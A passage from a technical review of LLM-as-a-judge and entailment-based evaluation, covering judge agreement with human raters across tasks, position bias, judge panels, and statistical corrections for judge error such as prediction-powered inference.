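On CNN/DailyMail, where each "claim" is a whole summary of several sentences, the decision model accepted 97% of the faithful summaries but missed 36 of the 57 unfaithful ones. It typically missed summaries that swapped two sides, gave a wrong time or quantity, or included a writer whom the article never names. GauntletScore caught 12 more, often because it read the summary one sentence at a time. On a sample of these summaries, the frontier model did nearly as well as GauntletScore while reading each one only once, which fits the pattern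 that stronger models need less splitting of the text. With only 57 unfaithful summaries, all of these percentages are rough.

Models with similar balanced accuracy can flag different claims as unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck have similar averages, but on 5 of Godbole and Jia's 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. A model can also have high balanced accuracy when most of its flags are wrong. On RAGTruth, the largest dataset, GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. It flags about 1,150 of the 1,269 unsupported claims, but also about 2,280 of the 15,102 supported ones, so roughly two in three of its flags are false alarms.

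Checkers' tendency to penalise paraphrase complicates comparisons between current models. Vectara, a company that publishes error rates for LLM summaries, measures them with its small checker HHEM. Hobbs and Hinson cite its October 2026 table, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, has 5.6%. The newer models may add more unsupported facts, but they may also paraphrase more, and HHEM may penalise that as other checkers do. If people annotated a few hundred of the flagged summaries, their labels would show which explanation is right.

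### Faithful summaries that are still bad

An entailment model can be useful for checking whether a source supports a summary, if the texts are of a length it handles well, but useless as a score of overall quality. In Laban and colleagues' example, deleting the third sentence, which is wrong, raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985. Deleting the first sentence as well raises it to 0.99, although this removes half of the summary's correct content. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a program that copied the article would make no errors by this measure. Measuring coverage, coherence and length requires other scores.

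The choice of premise matters as much. The scores of the entailment model CE-DeBERTa, which went in the wrong direction on questions in the payment experiments, had a correlation of only 0.07 with word overlap on summaries. For summaries, the model used a reference summary as the premise instead of the article. If the reference gives the result of a match and the output gives the venue, the article may support both, but the correct label is "neutral" because the reference doesn't mention the venue. Even a perfect entailment model would therefore give many faithful summaries a low score in that experiment. The trained version of SummaC, which uses the article as the premise and compares single sentences, distinguished consistent from inconsistent SummEval summaries with a balanced accuracy of 81.7%.

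## The same LLM judge on many different tasks

An encoder trained for entailment can only check entailment, but a developer can give an LLM judge a new task by rewriting its prompt. Teams therefore tend to choose one model, often because it did well in a published test, and use it for everything. This is risky. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was good at rating translations of code but poor at rating summaries of code.

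### One judge on twenty tasks

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 datasets that people had already rated, with more than 70,000 items in all, and had 11 LLMs rate the items again. The prompt usually repeated the instructions given to the human raters and told the model not to explain its answer. The table gives GPT-4o's results on some of the tasks, as Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman correlation for graded ratings. Where the data allow it, the last column shows how well one person's ratings match the combined ratings of all the human raters.

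| What the judge assesses | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | |
| The same, with wrong answers written to mislead | kappa | 0.58 | |
| Whether a summary fits its article | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a logical argument is sound | kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | kappa | 0.34 | |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
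| Solutions to school mathematics problems | Spearman | 0.82 | |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Chinese–English translations from 2020 | Spearman | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chinese–English translations from 2023 | Spearman | 0.17 | |

Kappa and Spearman aren't comparable, but each varies very widely across tasks. Switching to another judge mostly changes which tasks the judge does badly on. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, did better than GPT-4o on grammar (0.55 against 0.34), but its kappa on the misleading answers was only 0.06.

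All the judges correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and LLMs both rely on surface features. However, the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the difference may come from the tasks. On SummEval, where both groups rated the same summaries, Cong and colleagues found that the judges were much closer to the experts than to the non-experts.

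The negative kappa for safety is odd. The models' preference for "unsafe" and "unsure" over "safe" can't fully explain it, because a judge that avoids a label regardless of the conversation has a kappa near 0. A kappa of −0.24 means the judge's labels tend to go against the human ones, and all six judges that reliably gave usable answers had negative values on this dataset.

Medical studies show a similar spread. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 of them. They compare 13 correlations between LLM judges and experts, which range from 0.40 to 0.94 with a median of 0.69. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 on the quality of medical images, but a correlation of only 0.48 on counselling responses. Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the experts' opinions. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts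 on only 51%.

### Three benchmarks and 21 judges

The judges in JUDGE-BENCH date from 2024. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including newer models, on the same three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench tests agreement with human preferences, JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer, and RewardBench pairs one chosen answer with one rejected answer. The table gives kappa for six of the judges.

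| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 |

On MT-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B is almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, but on JudgeBench its kappa is less than a third of Claude's. It drops from 5th place to 20th, a fall of 15 places in the paper's table, although the abstract gives 14 as the largest shift. These ranks exaggerate the instability somewhat, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differ by only 0.006 on average. That is well within sampling error, so their order is partly due to chance. The differences on JudgeBench are far too large to be explained by sampling error.

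On MT-Bench, the judges' kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than their raw agreement, which was 79% to 85%. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but that seems to be only part of the reason. If chance were the only cause, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70 with two equally common verdicts and 0.78 with three, but no judge's kappa exceeded 0.51.

The rest of the gap between raw agreement and kappa probably comes from ties. Raw agreement excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If people called one pair in six a tie and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the other pairs would give a kappa of 0.50, which is close to the best results. Much of the gap may therefore come from judges and people disagreeing about which answers are equally good.

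The same study measured *position bias*, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Each judge judged every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. If it declared few ties, it must have contradicted itself on at least 38% of pairs by choosing the same position in both orders. Yet its repeatability was 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges tested for repeatability. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but a position bias of 12.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

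The order of the answers also matters more on hard tasks. When the two answers were swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B the figure rose from 8% to 25%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct is presumably more easily swayed by position. Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so some judges might do better on JudgeBench with it on.

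### When a judge can replace a person

The favourable view of LLM judges goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) later tested 54 models, and 27 reached the top tier by agreeing with people about as well as people agree with each other, or better. The models compared answers with reference answers, a task that suits LLMs.

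Both studies use human agreement as the standard, which is fairer than expecting a judge to match people perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this standard into a rule for deciding whether a judge may replace human raters. Suppose three people have labelled the same 100 answers. The test leaves out one of them, Anna, and measures how close her label for each answer is to the labels of the other two. It then does the same for the judge's label. Let $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of answers on which the judge is at least as close as Anna, and $\rho_{\text{Anna}}$ the share on which Anna is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge wins against Anna if a significance test supports

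$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{Anna}} - \varepsilon$$

The test repeats this for the other two people and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance ε accounts for the judge being cheaper than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2 and enough answers, the judge can win even if its share is 75% and Anna's is 85%. A judge that passes is therefore not much worse than a typical rater, and may be better.

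Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed with some prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. On SummEval, none passed with a plain prompt, but two did when the prompt included four rated examples.

The method can also favor a judge whose ratings correlate poorly with human ratings, as it did on SummEval. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.54, and Mistral 7B's at only 0.12. But Mistral was at least as close as the left-out expert on 62% of ratings, and GPT-4o on only 48%. Most SummEval summaries get high marks for consistency and fluency, so a judge that gives everything high marks is usually close to the experts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven distribution of ratings is part of the cause and suggest a correction.

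*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to datasets in which different people rate different items. The test draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) before and after. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

They tested 18 judges, including several current ones, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, or 35%. With each judge's best prompt, the number rises to 95, or 47%, but this is somewhat optimistic because they used the same test to choose the prompt and to decide whether the judge passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

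One dataset, of labelled photographs, has known correct answers. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and 8 of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when a correct label exists.

These results can also be used to estimate how well a judge agrees with a single person. Three raters form three pairs, and after the replacement two of those pairs include the judge. If $R_h$ is the agreement among people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the replacement, the judge's agreement with one person is roughly $(3R_m - R_h)/2$. The formula is approximate because it ignores differences in how often the judge and the people use each label. The table gives the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro when prompted to reason step by step.

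| Dataset | People with each other | After replacing one person | Judge with one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Moral judgments (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Preferred answers (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.07 |
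| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In the first four rows, the judge agrees with a human rater more closely than another human rater would. This is possible because a judge's ratings can contain less random error than one person's. Someone who needs one more rater for these tasks could reasonably use Gemini. None of the judges in the study passed on persuasion or loneliness.

The safety row casts doubt on the negative kappas in JUDGE-BENCH. By the same estimate, ten of the eleven text judges that Omar and colleagues tested agree weakly but positively with people on conversations from the same collection, and the eleventh judge's agreement is close to zero. The negative kappas therefore probably come from the older models, the prompt or the way the labels were coded. Running one of the older judges with the newer prompt would help show which.

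### Why the task matters so much

A judge may fail because it can't do the task itself. The JudgeBench results fit this explanation well, since the answers there are objectively right or wrong and stronger models are far better at telling them apart. Krumdick and colleagues also found that, without a reference answer, judges were much worse at grading answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

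*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares how well two judges match human ratings in different subjects. Nine people rated 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the two judges rated them too. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and both judges are small and old. The table gives the judges' Pearson correlations with the average human rating.

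| Category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Instruction following | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Qwen 2.5 7B is much better at mathematics than Llama 3 8B, so the gap in that row is expected if judging depends on ability. But each category has only 60 answers, which gives a correlation near zero a margin of error of about ±0.25, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. A lack of ability doesn't explain the low figures for writing as well, because a model of this size can write far better than GPT-2.

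On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested had kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 with people. The three experts whose MT-Bench ratings Calderon and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.49 with each other, so the best judges agree with people about as well as the experts agree with each other. Human disagreement would explain why the judges' kappas are so close together, because once a judge reaches the level of human agreement, a better model has little room to improve the score.

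The human figures in JUDGE-BENCH make this harder to see, because each person's ratings are included in the combined ratings they are compared with. If three people rated at random, each would still have a correlation of about 0.58 (1/√3) with the average of the three. The human correlation for Topical Chat is 0.56, and alpha among its raters is only 0.08. GPT-4o's correlation on that dataset may therefore be low mainly because the human ratings are mostly noise.

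A similar problem affects *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated how comprehensively each assessment covered the required legal steps. The LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges' ratings reflect a pattern shared among models rather than human judgment.

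The data only weakly support this conclusion. If a single student's ratings have a repeatability of 0.09, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23 for the average of three. The highest expected correlation with that average is then √0.23 = 0.48. Correcting for this noise raises GPT-5.5's correlation from 0.33 to about 0.69 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.16 to 0.33. The correction is rough because alpha also counts differences in strictness, which don't affect the correlation with the average. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11), so any shared pattern doesn't extend to every criterion.

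Disagreement among people can't be the general explanation, though. Tiwari's raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, which is high for a 0 to 100 scale, and both judges still did badly. People also agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness dataset and completely on the logical arguments in JUDGE-BENCH.

Low correlations also occur when outputs differ little in quality. The legal assessments are probably an example, because the students' average ratings for the three prompts that GPT-5.4 received were all between 3.9 and 4.5 out of 5. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, even though their alpha was near zero. When Raina and colleagues averaged over cases, the students and the judges put the three prompts in the same order. A narrower range of quality may also have contributed to GPT-4o's drop from 0.54 to 0.17 on Chinese–English translations,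 since translation systems improved between 2020 and 2023. But the rating scale and the raters also changed, so the cause is uncertain.

In other cases, most clearly persuasion, the judge seems to measure something other than what people have in mind. People agree with each other only modestly on persuasion, at 0.31, but the estimated agreement between a judge and a person is lower still, between −0.14 and 0.12 for all eleven text judges. The three Gemini models have the lowest values, and the small open models Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 4B have the highest, which is the opposite of the order one would expect if the problem were a lack of ability.

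Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested for this kind of failure by editing scientific claims. Seven judges had to decide whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the claim's form, such as its length or format. Others changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits to form, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They detected edits that made a claim broader 12 percentage points more often than edits that made it more confident.

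The 31.9% depends partly on how the researchers converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts. They used a cut-off at which harmless edits rarely changed the verdict, so some scores may have moved in the right direction without crossing it. Even so, these judges would have looked excellent in a test that used only harmless edits.

Chen and colleagues also found that simple models using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge could reach fairly high agreement there without assessing the content. It is therefore a little surprising that Norman and colleagues found that answer length had almost no effect on any judge's verdicts on MT-Bench. The verdicts of a judge that matches most of the human votes should show some relation to form, although length is only one part of it.

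A developer can narrow down the cause with about a hundred outputs. Two people can rate each output to measure how much people disagree and how much quality varies. The developer can also have the judge do the task itself to test whether it has the ability. If none of these is the problem, the judge probably applies the criterion differently from the raters, and a clearer prompt or some rated examples may help.

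### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to average the scores of several judges or take a majority vote. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ judges has a correlation of $r$ with true quality, and any two judges have a correlation of $c$ with each other. The correlation of their average with quality is

$$r_{\text{panel}} = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

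The next table assumes r = 0.5. If the judges have nothing in common except that they all partly track quality, c = r² = 0.25. Shared errors make c larger.

| Judges in the panel | c = 0.25 | c = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.65 |

With c = 0.60, nine judges do worse than three judges whose errors are independent. Shared errors also limit majority votes. If three judges are each right on 80% of answers and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 90%. If each is still right on 80% but all three are wrong on the same tenth of the answers, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right on 87%. Adding more judges that are wrong on that same tenth cannot raise this above 90%.

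Real judges seem to share many of their errors. In Tiwari's data, the two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with people. A version of the formula for unequal judges gives their average score a correlation of 0.35 with people, hardly better than Qwen alone. If the judges had shared nothing but their relation to human ratings, that correlation would have been 0.42. For the human-rights cases, treating the judges' alpha of 0.41 as their average correlation gives about 0.31 for a panel of all three, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.33. Those judges came from three different companies, so choosing different developers doesn't guarantee different errors.

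Direct tests of panels also show small gains at best. Calderon and colleagues combined several LLMs and prompts and found no improvement over a single LLM with four examples in its prompt. Omar and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts for the same judge, which raised the pass rate from 37% with the simplest prompt to 41%. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.90 and 0.96 for medical panels, near the top of their range, but those panels did different tasks from the single judges, so the comparison doesn't show that voting helped.

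Swapping the order of the answers exposes a position bias even when all the judges on a panel share it, but shared errors of knowledge or interpretation are harder to deal with. Before paying for a second judge, a developer can check how often that judge is right on the human-rated outputs that the first judge got wrong. If it is usually wrong on those too, the money would be better spent on a reference answer or a human rater.

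## Reporting a model's accuracy, and comparing two models, with a judge that errs

Developers usually report a model's accuracy as the share of its answers that a judge passes. This number is biased unless the judge is perfect, and the direction of the bias depends on how good the model is.

### What the judged accuracy measures

Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes a correct answer with probability $q_1$ and an incorrect one with probability $1-q_0$, so the share it passes is on average

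$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the formula becomes p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model that is right half of the time gets a measured accuracy of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The two kinds of error cancel only when true accuracy is 75%. Differences between models shrink to 60% of their true size, so a true lead of 10 points is measured as 6.

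A judge can look better than it is when its errors cancel, as happened with Llama 3.3 70B on Libovický and colleagues' local-facts questions. At that judge's error rates, the errors cancel when the models' true accuracy is about 38%, which is not far from their actual average. If the models had answered 80% of the questions correctly, the same judge would have reported 72%.

The slope of the line, $q_0+q_1-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. If $q_0+q_1$ is below 1, the slope is negative and better models score lower. For example, with $q_1 = 0.4$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, a model that answers 50% of questions correctly scores 45%, and one that answers 90% correctly scores 41%.

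Even a fairly competent judge can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, 70 of which are right. One model is right on the same 70 questions and 10 others, and a second model is right on the same 70 and 20 others. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the judge agrees with the first model on 90 questions and with the second, more accurate model on only 80. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that such a judge completely reverses the ranking of any set of models that are right wherever it is right. The effect is weaker with more answer options, because two wrong answers can differ. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for a multiple-choice test, the ranking of ten leading models from 2024 was badly scrambled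 but not reversed.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. They assume that $q_0+q_1$ is above 1 and that the two rates hold for the answers being scored. The second assumption often fails when a developer compares two models.

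### A false lead that the correction widens

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B answers 66% correctly. B writes more persuasively, so the judge passes a larger share of both its correct and its wrong answers than of A's.

| | Model A | Model B | Lead of B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 66% | −4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 | |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.60 | |
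| Judged accuracy | 72% | 76.3% | +4.3 |
| Both corrected with A's rates | 70% | 77.2% | +7.2 |
| Each corrected with its own rates | 70% | 66% | −4 |

The raw scores put the worse model ahead, and correcting both with A's rates widens its lead. When both corrections use the same rates, the difference between the corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J, here 4.3/0.6. Since J is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge, a shared correction always enlarges the lead and never reverses it.

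A judge that agrees with people at a high rate can still rank two models wrongly. In this example the judge is right on 84% of A's answers and 83% of B's. Dorner and colleagues showed that if we know only that a judge is right on a share r of each model's answers, we can be certain it ranks two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). For a judge that is right on 85% of answers, the difference must exceed 30 percentage points.

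Sharing the rates is tempting because it saves work. A developer who has human labels for last year's model can correct the scores of every later model without new ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, worked out what this costs. If a model with true accuracy θ has rates $q_1$ and $q_0$, and the developer corrects its score with borrowed rates $q_1'$ and $q_0'$, the error with plenty of data is

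$$\frac{\theta\,(q_1-q_1') - (1-\theta)(q_0-q_0')}{q_0'+q_1'-1}$$

For model B this is (0.66 × 0.05 + 0.34 × 0.10)/0.6, or 11.2 points. Because the sum is divided by the borrowed J, any mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

Fiedler proposes checking that J is reasonably high for both models, and that the difference between the two values is close to zero, before trusting a corrected comparison. The second check is too lenient. In the example, B's corrected score is off by 11 points even though J is 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. A higher sensitivity and a lower specificity partly cancel in J, but both raise the borrowed estimate. Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes sensitivity and specificity, and comparing each between the two models would reveal the problem.

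### The wrong winner in biology

Fiedler tested the methods on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracies. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the models' reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided, without the answer key, whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample. For the shared correction, Fiedler used labels for Qwen only, as if it were an older model that people had already checked.

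The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen on the biology questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 [−17.3, −7.9] | −11.5 [−16.5, −6.3] |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | −33.0 [−49.3, −19.4] | −21.8 [−34.1, −11.7] |
| Each corrected with its own rates | −0.2 [−63.5, +52.8] | −6.6 [−64.1, +34.6] |

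Both judges picked the wrong winner, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the false lead. Its intervals are far from zero, so a reader would take the result as settled. Using separate rates for each model removes the false confidence, but the intervals are then too wide to show which model is better. They are so wide because the correction divides by J, which for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other.

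Both judges passed at least 97% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The exact match between the judges on Gemma 3 suggests a common cause, which may have little to do with their knowledge of biology. If Gemma 3 sometimes gave the right letter with hardly any reasoning, a judge following its instructions would have to reject the answer, while the answer key would count it as correct. Reading a few dozen of the rejected answers would show whether this happened.

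In mathematics the two models were nearly tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by a true difference of 0.3 points. The raw scores put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 points with one judge and 3.8 with the other, and the shared correction widened those gaps to 8.9 and 5.7 points. All four intervals exclude zero. The difference in J was not statistically significant for either judge, so Fiedler's second check gave no clear warning.

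### Estimating the rates from human labels

The rates have to come from somewhere, and Lee and colleagues estimate them from a *calibration sample*, a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. With $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers in this sample, and n further answers that only the judge has marked, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

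The first term shrinks as the judge marks more answers, which costs little. The other two shrink only with more human labels. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, ordinary 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

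Correcting for the judge's errors widens the interval. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring it below 10 points, but that case is unusually favourable because the judged accuracy is 30%, which these rates correct to exactly zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. For model A, with a true accuracy of 70%, 200 labels give an interval of about 16 points even if the judge marks unlimited answers. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 540 labels. The paper also gives a procedure for choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to label, starting from a pilot of ten each. For model A, this would mean labelling about 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers, which narrows the interval by less than half a point.

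On real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so their intervals don't account for disagreement among people. They also assume that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration sample as on the new answers. If length affects the judge, a developer can estimate the rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group and combine the results, though each additional group needs its own labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related method that lets the rates differ between kinds of output.

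### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route. They don't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. They take the judge's average over a large set of answers and subtract the judge's average error, measured on a small labelled set:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{judge}_j - \text{human}_j\right)$$

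Suppose the judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers, and people mark a random sample of 200 other answers from the same model. They find 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The judge passes 126 of the correct answers and 18 of the incorrect ones. That makes 144 passes, 4 more than the number of correct answers, so the judge overstates accuracy on this sample by 4/200, or 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 74 − 2 = 72%.

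Of the 200 answers, the judge marked 18 too high and 14 too low, so its errors have a variance of 32/200 − 0.02² = 0.16. Dividing this by 200, adding 0.19/10,000 for the 10,000 answers, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points.

| Estimate from the same data | Accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 |
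| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 73.3% | ±8.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 72.0% | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 71.2% | ±5.1 |

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023). The plain method can do worse than the labels alone if the judge is poor. The tuned version starts from the human average, here 70%, and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's two pass rates (74% and 72%). The fraction, here 0.61, is the one that minimises the variance. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the fraction falls to about zero and the estimate is close to the human average.

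Subtracting the judge's error on labelled answers from its pass rate works only if those answers are a random sample of the same model's answers to the same kind of question, and the developer has not used them to adjust the judge. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the questions that matter, but the labelled set comes from harder questions, on which it is right 50% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of the labelled answers, which is 10 points too many, and 72% of the answers to the questions that matter. Subtracting 10 from 72 gives 62%, which is 8 points too low. The correction by sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 70%, provided the judge's rates are the same on hard and easy questions. Lee and colleagues call this assumption realistic when the judge and its prompt stay the same, but the biology results show that it can fail badly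 when the model changes.

Prediction-powered inference therefore needs labels for each model in a comparison. Fiedler gave it the same total number of labels as the shared correction, half for each model. In mathematics, it put Gemma 3 behind by just under 1 point, with an interval that included the true lead of 0.3 points. In biology, it correctly identified the better model but overstated its 4.8-point lead, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points. Doubling the labels hardly changed this, and three of the four intervals excluded the true lead.

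The labelled sample is a better explanation for the overestimate than the poor judges, to which Fiedler attributes it. The published rates imply that Gemma 3 was right on 193 of the 239 labelled biology questions and Qwen on 163, a lead of 12.6 points, so an estimate from the labels alone would have been nearly as misleading. Repeating the analysis with other random splits of the questions would show whether the method is at fault or the split was unlucky.

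### How many labels a judge can save

In the worked example, the tuned estimate is about as precise as 316 human labels would be on their own, so the judge saved 116 labels. Marking more answers with the judge would hardly have helped. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels for the model being evaluated. In the example ρ² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6. The result covers every unbiased method that works with yes-or-no scores and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict the judge's errors.

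Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge is right about at least half of a model's answers, but is no more accurate than the model itself, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it marks. In their experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

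The same quantity, ρ², determines when the correction by sensitivity and specificity is worth using. If the calibration sample is drawn at random from the model's own answers and the judge marks an unlimited number of others, the variance formula above simplifies to $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$ times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. The correction therefore has lower variance than the labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5, which the theorem rules out when the judge is no better than the model. In that case, a developer who pays for fresh labels should average them or use the tuned estimate. The correction saves labels only when it reuses old ones, and it then depends on the assumption that failed in biology.

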